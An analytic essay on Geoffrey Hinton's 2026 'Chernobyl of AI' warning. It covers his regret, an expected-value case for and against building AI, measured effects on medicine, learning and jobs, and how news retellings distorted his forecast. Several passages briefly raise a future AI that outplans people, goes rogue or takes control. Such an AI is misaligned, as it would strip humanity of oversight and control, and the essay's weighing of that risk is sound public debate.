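The two dangers also call for different preparations. Spare transformers, crews who can run a grid by hand and protected copies of bank records would shorten a Chernobyl-scale incident, whoever caused it. They would do little against a system that could outplan the people using them, so the useful work on that danger has to be done before anyone builds such a system.

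## Whether humanity would have been better off without AI

In The Guardian interview, as quoted by TechRadar, Hinton also said of AI, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it." He was raising a possibility, not claiming that AI has done more harm than good or that it will. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well could say the same.

Hinton described two possible futures. In one, AI makes life wonderful. In the other, according to Williams (2026) in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*, people fail to manage its risks and end up with mass unemployment and serious cultural problems. TechRadar's account of the second future adds "a huge gap between rich and poor" and "society being torn apart". Hinton expects people to find out within ten years, perhaps sooner, whether they can manage the risks. Until then, nobody can answer his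 question of whether humanity would have been better off without AI, because the answer depends on which future occurs.

In a BBC interview in January, summarised in Stellar Moments' *We Created Beings More Intelligent Than Us, and We're Not Ready* (2026), Hinton had explained how the bad future might come about. Technology companies are investing about a trillion dollars in data centres and chips. Hinton thinks subscriptions cannot earn that back, so the companies will have to sell tools that replace workers. People who lose their jobs would then buy less, the gap between rich and poor would widen, and violence and unrest would follow.

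The arithmetic gives Hinton's argument some support. To recover $1 trillion in five years from subscriptions at $20 a month, the companies would need more than 800 million paying customers, even if they spent nothing on electricity or staff. But they can also sell advertising, or tools that help workers do more without replacing them. The size of the investment creates pressure to cut jobs but does not make mass unemployment inevitable.

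### How Hinton's regret has changed

In spring 2023, Hinton told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI (Fortune, 2023). He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). Days later he wrote on Twitter that AI had "so much possible benefit" that people should continue to develop it while putting comparable resources into safety. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic". Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton thought stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries compete.

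When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances but was worried about the overall consequences, according to The Jordan Times. In Stockholm that December, he said again that he would do the same, Deschamps (2024) reported. "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier," he added, according to rdnewsNOW.

Hinton gave his fullest explanation a year later, in a conference interview with the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao, which Sun (2025) reports in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*. He said guilty regret is for people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong. He feels none, because he had expected AI to be mainly good and was not very aware of the risks. In hindsight, he regrets a little that AI is arriving faster than expected and may not leave people enough time to learn to live with it.

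NDTV reported that by January 2026 Hinton was "very sad" that he had put his life into something now so dangerous, and that people were not taking the dangers seriously enough. He said in the same interview that he would not undo AI, because others would have developed it without him.

His judgement of his own conduct has therefore hardly changed since 2024, while his view of the technology has become gloomier. Kennedy reports that he has also gone from dismissing a pause to wanting a slowdown. But according to 虎嗅网, he said in October 2026 that people should not refuse to use AI because of its risks, since it is already so valuable in science, medicine and education. He uses it himself. When he described a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm to a GPT model, it designed an experiment, ran the code and gave him results within minutes, work that used to take about a week.

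### What the "normal excuse" covers

Hinton told Zhao that without him, "things might have been delayed a week or two", Sun reported. Other researchers worked out versions of the training method he made famous, some of them years before he did, so he was not irreplaceable. But his estimate is probably too low, because neural networks were out of fashion for much of his career and few people were ready to take his place.

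Even if the figure is right, it is a weak defence that others would have done Hinton's work. A burglar is not excused because another burglar was on the way. Hinton's better defence is that he did not foresee the danger, which would hold even if nobody else could have done his work. And if he deserves no blame for the harm because others would have caused it, then by the same reasoning he deserves no credit for any patient whose cancer AI detects.

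The excuse is even weaker for the field as a whole. Suppose 1,000 researchers each brought AI forward by two weeks, and the effects added up. Each could truthfully say that their own work made almost no difference, yet together they would have brought AI forward by about 38 years.

The excuse that somebody else would have done the work doesn't help to decide whether AI is good, since somebody else would eventually have discovered both penicillin and nerve gas. But it does affect the comparison with a world without AI. If others would have done the work, Hinton could only have delayed AI slightly by staying out of the field, and a world without AI would have required nearly everyone to stay out.

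### A world without which AI?

"AI" covers technologies with very different benefits and dangers, and Hinton's "it" could mean any of them.

| What the world would lack | What people would lose | Which of Hinton's fears would go away |
|---|---|---|
| All machine learning | Good spam filters, fraud detection, machine translation and AI that reads medical scans, as well as everything below | All those about AI |
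| Chatbots and AI agents | AI tutors, diagnostic systems, and help with programming and mathematics | Rogue agents and most of the job losses, and probably superintelligence |
| Only superintelligence | Discoveries that people and weaker AI could not make | An AI takeover, but not blackouts or unemployment |

Few people would give up machine translation and fraud detection to be rid of chatbots, but many more might give up superintelligence to keep the rest of AI. Superintelligence is also the only one of the three that people can still choose not to build, since the others exist and anyone can download capable models. However, all three come from the same line of research, so a company improving its chatbot may also be getting closer to superintelligence.

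### How the odds change the answer

Suppose that a world without AI is worth 100 points, counting everything people care about. A world in which AI goes well is worth 120, one in which it tears society apart is worth 40, and one in which it ends humanity is worth 0. These numbers are invented. The expected value of developing AI is the worth of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. With a 10% chance that AI tears society apart, and otherwise a good outcome, it is

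0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 40 = 112

which is better than 100. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, with one kind of bad outcome at a time.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Expected value if it tears society apart | Expected value if it ends humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 119 | 119 |
| 10% | 112 | 108 |
| 20% | 104 | 96 |
| 30% | 96 | 84 |

If the danger is a broken society, developing AI is worth a risk of up to 25%. If the danger is the end of humanity, the limit is about 17%, which falls within Hinton's range of 10% to 20% for AI taking control. A takeover might be less bad than extinction, so his range does not fit the table exactly. But two people who agreed on the value of every outcome could still disagree about building AI because one put the risk at 10% and the other at 20%.

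If a good outcome were worth 200 points, the limit for a risk to humanity's existence would rise from 17% to 50%. The way people share the gain also matters, because an average of 120 points could mean that half the population has 180 and the other half has 60. The poorer half would then have been better off without AI.

The period can matter more than either. The table assumes that the gains last as long as the losses. But AI might add 20 points in this century only, because people would eventually have made the same discoveries without it. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 1,000 centuries worth 100 points each, any risk of extinction above 0.02% would outweigh that gain. Someone who counts only people alive today would accept a far larger risk.

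### Benefits and harms measured so far

Some of AI's most impressive results are in medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested an AI diagnostic system and practising doctors on simulated versions of difficult published cases, in which both could ask questions and order tests. The system diagnosed up to 85.5% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for the doctors.

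The comparison favored the system. Microsoft was testing its own product, the doctors could not look anything up or consult a specialist, and a simulated patient cannot get better or worse. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women found a smaller but more reliable benefit. Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health (2025) that radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but finding the others early could save lives.

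AI's effect on education is less clear. Hinton told the BBC that a teacher mostly answers questions the pupils were not asking, whereas an AI tutor can answer the one a pupil has just thought of. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that students in a Harvard physics course learned more than twice as much with a carefully designed AI tutor as in an ordinary class, and in less time.

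*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a more worrying result from nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than those who practised without AI, but 17% lower in an exam where no one could use it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They scored 127% higher during practice than the students without AI, and about the same in the exam.

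The chatbot group's exam results fit Hinton's warning, reported by 虎嗅网, that students who rely on AI for answers may lose the ability to reason for themselves. The hints prevented most of that harm, so the harm depends a good deal on how developers design the tutor.

The evidence for Hinton's bad future on jobs is real but limited. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that US employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France (October 2026) saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (November 2026), which suggests that something other than AI was partly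 responsible.

A 13% fall is serious for a 23-year-old looking for a first job, and hiring fewer beginners now could cause a shortage of experienced staff in ten years, but a fall of that size is still far from mass unemployment.

### The argument that the benefits clearly win

About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could prevent or cure. If AI speeds up medical research, more people would die of these diseases without it. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown in AI would lead to deaths. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this more carefully, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

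Bostrom's comparison to a dying patient is a good answer to Hinton's remark that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. A healthy person should refuse to board, but a dying patient may sensibly accept an operation with a 10% risk. Since everyone alive today will otherwise die, the patient may be the better comparison for someone who cares only about people now living.

The argument is much stronger against never developing AI than against slowing it down. If AI prevented all deaths from the day it arrived, which is far too generous an assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths, or about 0.7% of the world's population. If developers used that year to reduce the risk of AI killing everyone from 10% to 9%, they would save 82 million lives on average, so the delay would be worth it. If the year made AI no safer, the delay would cause those 60 million deaths without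 reducing the risk. Some medical advances may need only specialised AI, which carries less risk than a system that is better than people at everything.

### Why nobody can settle it yet

The measured results are about existing models, while the argument is mostly about future ones. Better diagnosis is a reason to raise the 120 points in the example, and a wider jobs gap is a reason to lower them. Neither helps much in estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which can reverse the answer. Even the measured effects are hard to add up, because people disagree about how many correct diagnoses would make up for a lost job.

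Researchers also cannot observe the same world without AI. They can test an AI tutor by giving it to half of a group of schools, but they cannot run that kind of experiment on a whole economy. If wages rise or unrest spreads over the next few years, they will have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that AI is safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago. If the risk of a catastrophe were 20% over ten years and the same every year, there would still be a 91% chance of having none in the first four. If the risk grows as models improve, as Hinton expects, four years without one are even weaker evidence of safety.

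Waiting until 2036 may not settle the question either. If AI ruined society, many people would wish that nobody had invented it. But a good outcome would not show that developing AI had been a wise risk, just as passengers who get off a bus safely still don't know whether the chance of a crash was 10% or one in a million.

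## How the warning spread and changed in the news

The Guardian seems to have led its interview with the question of whether humanity would have been better off without AI. The article's web address ends in "better-off-without-ai", and the Chinese translation on Sina (新浪网) opens with a remark on the same question. Most sites that retold the interview put Chernobyl in the headline instead.

Twenty reports from November 2026, in nine languages, contain very little independent reporting. Fourteen credit The Guardian, and four more repeat the same forecast and almost certainly rest on the same interview. Of the other two, Sanganee's relied on The Telegraph, and Kennedy's came from her own interview with Hinton for Channel 4 News.

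The 18 reports based on The Guardian are therefore evidence of what one man said on one occasion, and they do not make his forecast more likely to come true. Readers may not notice this. In four experiments published in 2019, Yousif, Aboody and Keil compared people's confidence in a claim when several sources had reached it independently and when every report relied on the same source. People were equally confident in both cases, even just after saying that independent sources were more believable.

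### The path of the story

Robert Booth, The Guardian's UK technology editor, wrote the original article, which appeared on Tuesday 3 November. EconoTimes had a summary online by 1:05 a.m. UTC the next morning. The summary credited The Guardian in four of its seven paragraphs.

The story reached China, Denmark and Greece the same day. 新智元's *辛顿点名奥特曼马斯克扎克伯格* (2026), a post by a Chinese technology outlet, reduced the interview to a few lines. The Paper's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from a Shanghai news site, was longer. Madsen's article in Denmark and two more Chinese reports, by IT之家 and 凤凰网, followed within hours. Newpost's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προειδοποιεί* (2026), in Greek, came out that afternoon. Antipov's Russian article appeared on 5 November and Landymore's, on Futurism, on 7 November.

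A second wave of coverage began that weekend, mainly in southern Europe. RT en Español's *El 'padrino' de la IA* (2026) came out early on 8 November, and two big Italian newspapers, Corriere della Sera and Il Fatto Quotidiano, covered the interview the same day. Zazoom, an Italian site that lists other publications' stories, also carried their headlines. On Monday the story reached Ukraine in Internetua's *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»* (2026), six days after the original.

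The Dublin summit and the Channel 4 interview then gave news sites new reasons to write about Hinton. From mid-November, the Chernobyl forecast circulated alongside much larger claims about superintelligence, which made the two easier to confuse.

### What changed on the way

| Detail | The Guardian interview | Changed version | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Late 2026 or 2027 | By the end of 2026 | Il Fatto Quotidiano's headline |
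| Deadline | Late 2026 or 2027 | In the coming months | Internetua's headline |
| Condition | None | If people fail to take effective measures | The Paper |
| Events | A brownout or a financial failure | A brownout that causes a financial failure | Landymore |
| Attackers | Left open | Hackers who use AI | The Paper |
| Financial system | Does not specify which | One country's | Newpost |
| Financial system | Does not specify which | The whole world's | 凤凰网 |
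| Who would take notice | World leaders other than Trump | Everyone | Williams |
| Better off without AI | Possibly | Very likely | Newpost |

The changes to the deadline matter most for judging Hinton later. Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), which lists the Il Fatto Quotidiano story, has a headline in which he expects a Chernobyl "entro l'anno" (within the year). That shortens the window from almost 14 months to less than eight weeks. If the chance of such an incident by the end of 2027 is 10% to 20% and the risk is steady, the chance of one in those eight weeks is about 1% to 3%.

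Landymore and Newpost both wrote that the disaster was a matter of time, and a forecast without a deadline can never be proved wrong. The Paper added a condition about effective measures, which also makes the forecast harder to disprove. If nothing happened, Hinton's supporters could say that people had taken those measures. The interview as translated by 新浪网 contains no such condition.

The same translation helps explain why some outlets reported that Hinton predicted a disaster while others reported only that he warned of one. Hinton spoke with certainty, but The Guardian opened by summarizing him as saying that AI *could* cause a large accident. EconoTimes, following The Guardian, used the softer wording. A headline writer could use either version and be faithful to part of the article.

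Newpost's Greek version exaggerated Hinton's regret about AI but played down his fear of extinction. It told readers that he does not believe AI will become conscious and kill everyone. He had told The Guardian only that he was not a "doomer", and about two weeks later he told Kennedy that there was a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity.

The most drastic distortion appeared on 13 November, in Sanganee's preview of Hinton's appearance in Dublin that day. The headline was that AI will kill us in three years, a period that comes from Paul Christiano's forecast about losing control. The text never mentions three years, only Hinton's remark about 18 months. The headline probably came from The Telegraph, since the web address of the article Sanganee links to contains "it-could-kill-three-years". The Danish version changed "could" to "will".

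### Why the retellings differ

A headline has room for one claim, so qualifications are usually cut first. Of the 20 headlines, 15 mentioned Chernobyl and none mentioned testing or regulation. The omission matters because many people don't read the articles. Sundar and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that about three-quarters of the shares came from people who had not clicked the link first.

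Lack of space doesn't fully explain these omissions. 新智元's post is one of the shortest of the 20, yet it kept a caveat that most of the longer ones left out. It reports that Hinton told The Guardian his gut feeling was that people are still in control of AI, and it draws attention to the word for "gut feeling". According to 新浪网, he added that avoiding disaster would take an enormous effort, which people would probably make. Someone who read only the headlines would not guess that he had said anything so hopeful.

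Hinton's titles give the short versions of his warning more authority. Ten of the 20 headlines called him a "godfather" of AI, six mentioned his Nobel Prize, and Internetua called him the creator of AI. The titles help explain who he is, since few readers know his name, and news sites had used them long before November, as in Ma's headline about his predictions for 2026. But they lend weight to his claims about power grids and banks, which are outside his field.

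Translation caused other changes. Hinton spoke of a "massive brownout", but many languages have no everyday word for a brownout. The Paper rendered it well as a power shortage over a large area, while IT之家 and 凤凰网 described a large-scale blackout, which is a worse event. The same change appeared in English, without translation. The headline of Landymore's article has "Blackout" in quotation marks, though the article itself quotes Hinton as saying "brownout".

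Williams's article shows the clearest signs of having been translated into another language and back. In it, Hinton warns of a "massive partial blackout". The phrase is nearly contradictory, but it makes sense as a literal translation of *blackout parziale*, the Italian for brownout. He also says he is "not a catastrophist", rather than not a "doomer", and "catastrophist" resembles the Italian *catastrofista*. The article's headline nearly matches the Corriere della Sera headline listed in Zazoom's *Il Nobel Hinton* (2026).

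Several sentences in Williams's article also match the Italian quotations that Pace (2026) published a day later in *Il Nobel Geoffrey Hinton avverte*. Both writers probably used an earlier Italian article. Williams puts the altered wording in quotation marks, so anyone who copies it will credit Hinton with English sentences he never said.

Rewritten versions also place the warning beside unrelated news. A longer version of the Corriere della Sera headline, listed by Zazoom, adds that the BBC is preparing to hold out for 72 hours under a plan called "Black Sky". A reader could easily conclude from this that the BBC shared Hinton's forecast, although broadcasters have many other reasons to prepare for a power failure.

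An experiment by Jagiello and Hills (2018) suggests that such retelling tends to make frightening subjects more frightening. In each chain of eight people, the first read balanced articles and wrote a message for the second, who wrote one for the third, and so on. The messages became more negative along the chain, more so for nuclear power than for food additives. Showing the original information again to someone late in the chain did little to correct this. Journalists can check the original more easily than the participants could, but a comparison with Chernobyl evokes the same kind of fear.

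### What such coverage does to public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total to test whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were still much more concerned about the immediate harms.

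This supports Hinton's decision to speak out, because headlines can raise concern about the risks he cares about, apparently without crowding out other concerns. But the experiments measured people's answers soon after they read the headlines. They did not test a prediction with a deadline or ask the same people again after the deadline.

Even small publications can increase public discussion of a subject. In an experiment reported in 2017, King, Schneer and White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks. Over the following week, the number of social media posts about the broad policy area rose by about 63% of a normal day's total. The outlets coordinated to write original articles, so copies of a single interview may have less effect. More posts also do not mean that a government is closer to passing a law.

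Many Americans were uneasy about AI well before the warning. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37% in 2021. A poll after 3 November could not show how much Hinton had added to that concern, because the Dublin summit, Anthropic's stock market listing and a nationwide halt to US flights all happened in the same month. To measure the warning's effect, researchers would need to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with those of people who had not seen it.

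### Whether the attention helps Hinton

One argument for making a dramatic forecast is that a careful one would probably have gone unnoticed. Hinton has warned about AI since 2023, and the comparison with Chernobyl got this warning reported in nine languages in about a week. It also gave readers a concrete example, since people can picture a week without bank payments more easily than a machine with the wrong goals.

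The coverage included Hinton's warning more consistently than his proposed remedy. EconoTimes, Newpost and Williams left out his proposal for independent testing. 新浪网's translation includes it, along with his support for a plan backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries. The plan calls for compulsory tests of frontier models, independent evaluation and standards shared between governments. A reader who learns only that a catastrophe is coming has no particular reason to support these measures and may decide that nothing can be done.

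The dated forecast could also damage Hinton's credibility, because the deadline will most likely pass without a Chernobyl-scale incident. Critics could then cite a second failed date alongside his prediction about radiologists. The shortened versions will fail earlier. Someone who remembers only the Il Fatto Quotidiano headline may decide on 1 January 2027 that Hinton was wrong, a year before his own deadline.

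Research is divided on how much false alarms matter. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas with more past false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false warnings raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states, the actual rate of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people would take shelter.

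The comparison with tornado warnings is also generous to Hinton, because people who live where tornadoes are common know that they happen and that the next warning may be real, whereas nobody has yet seen a Chernobyl-scale AI incident. Predictions of climate catastrophe are a closer comparison. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 of them, and the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They argued that failed predictions weaken trust in the underlying science.

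Hinton could have lowered the risk to his credibility by giving a probability. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, and found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly. An estimate such as "perhaps a one in five chance by the end of 2027" would still have been alarming, and an uneventful 2027 would not have proved it wrong. News sites might have dropped the number, but Hinton could then have pointed to his original statement.

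He may have decided that the cause is worth the damage to his reputation. In the documentary that prompted the interview, according to 新浪网, he told the filmmakers that his standing lets him speak for people worried about AI, and that he needs to stake all of that standing on this cause.
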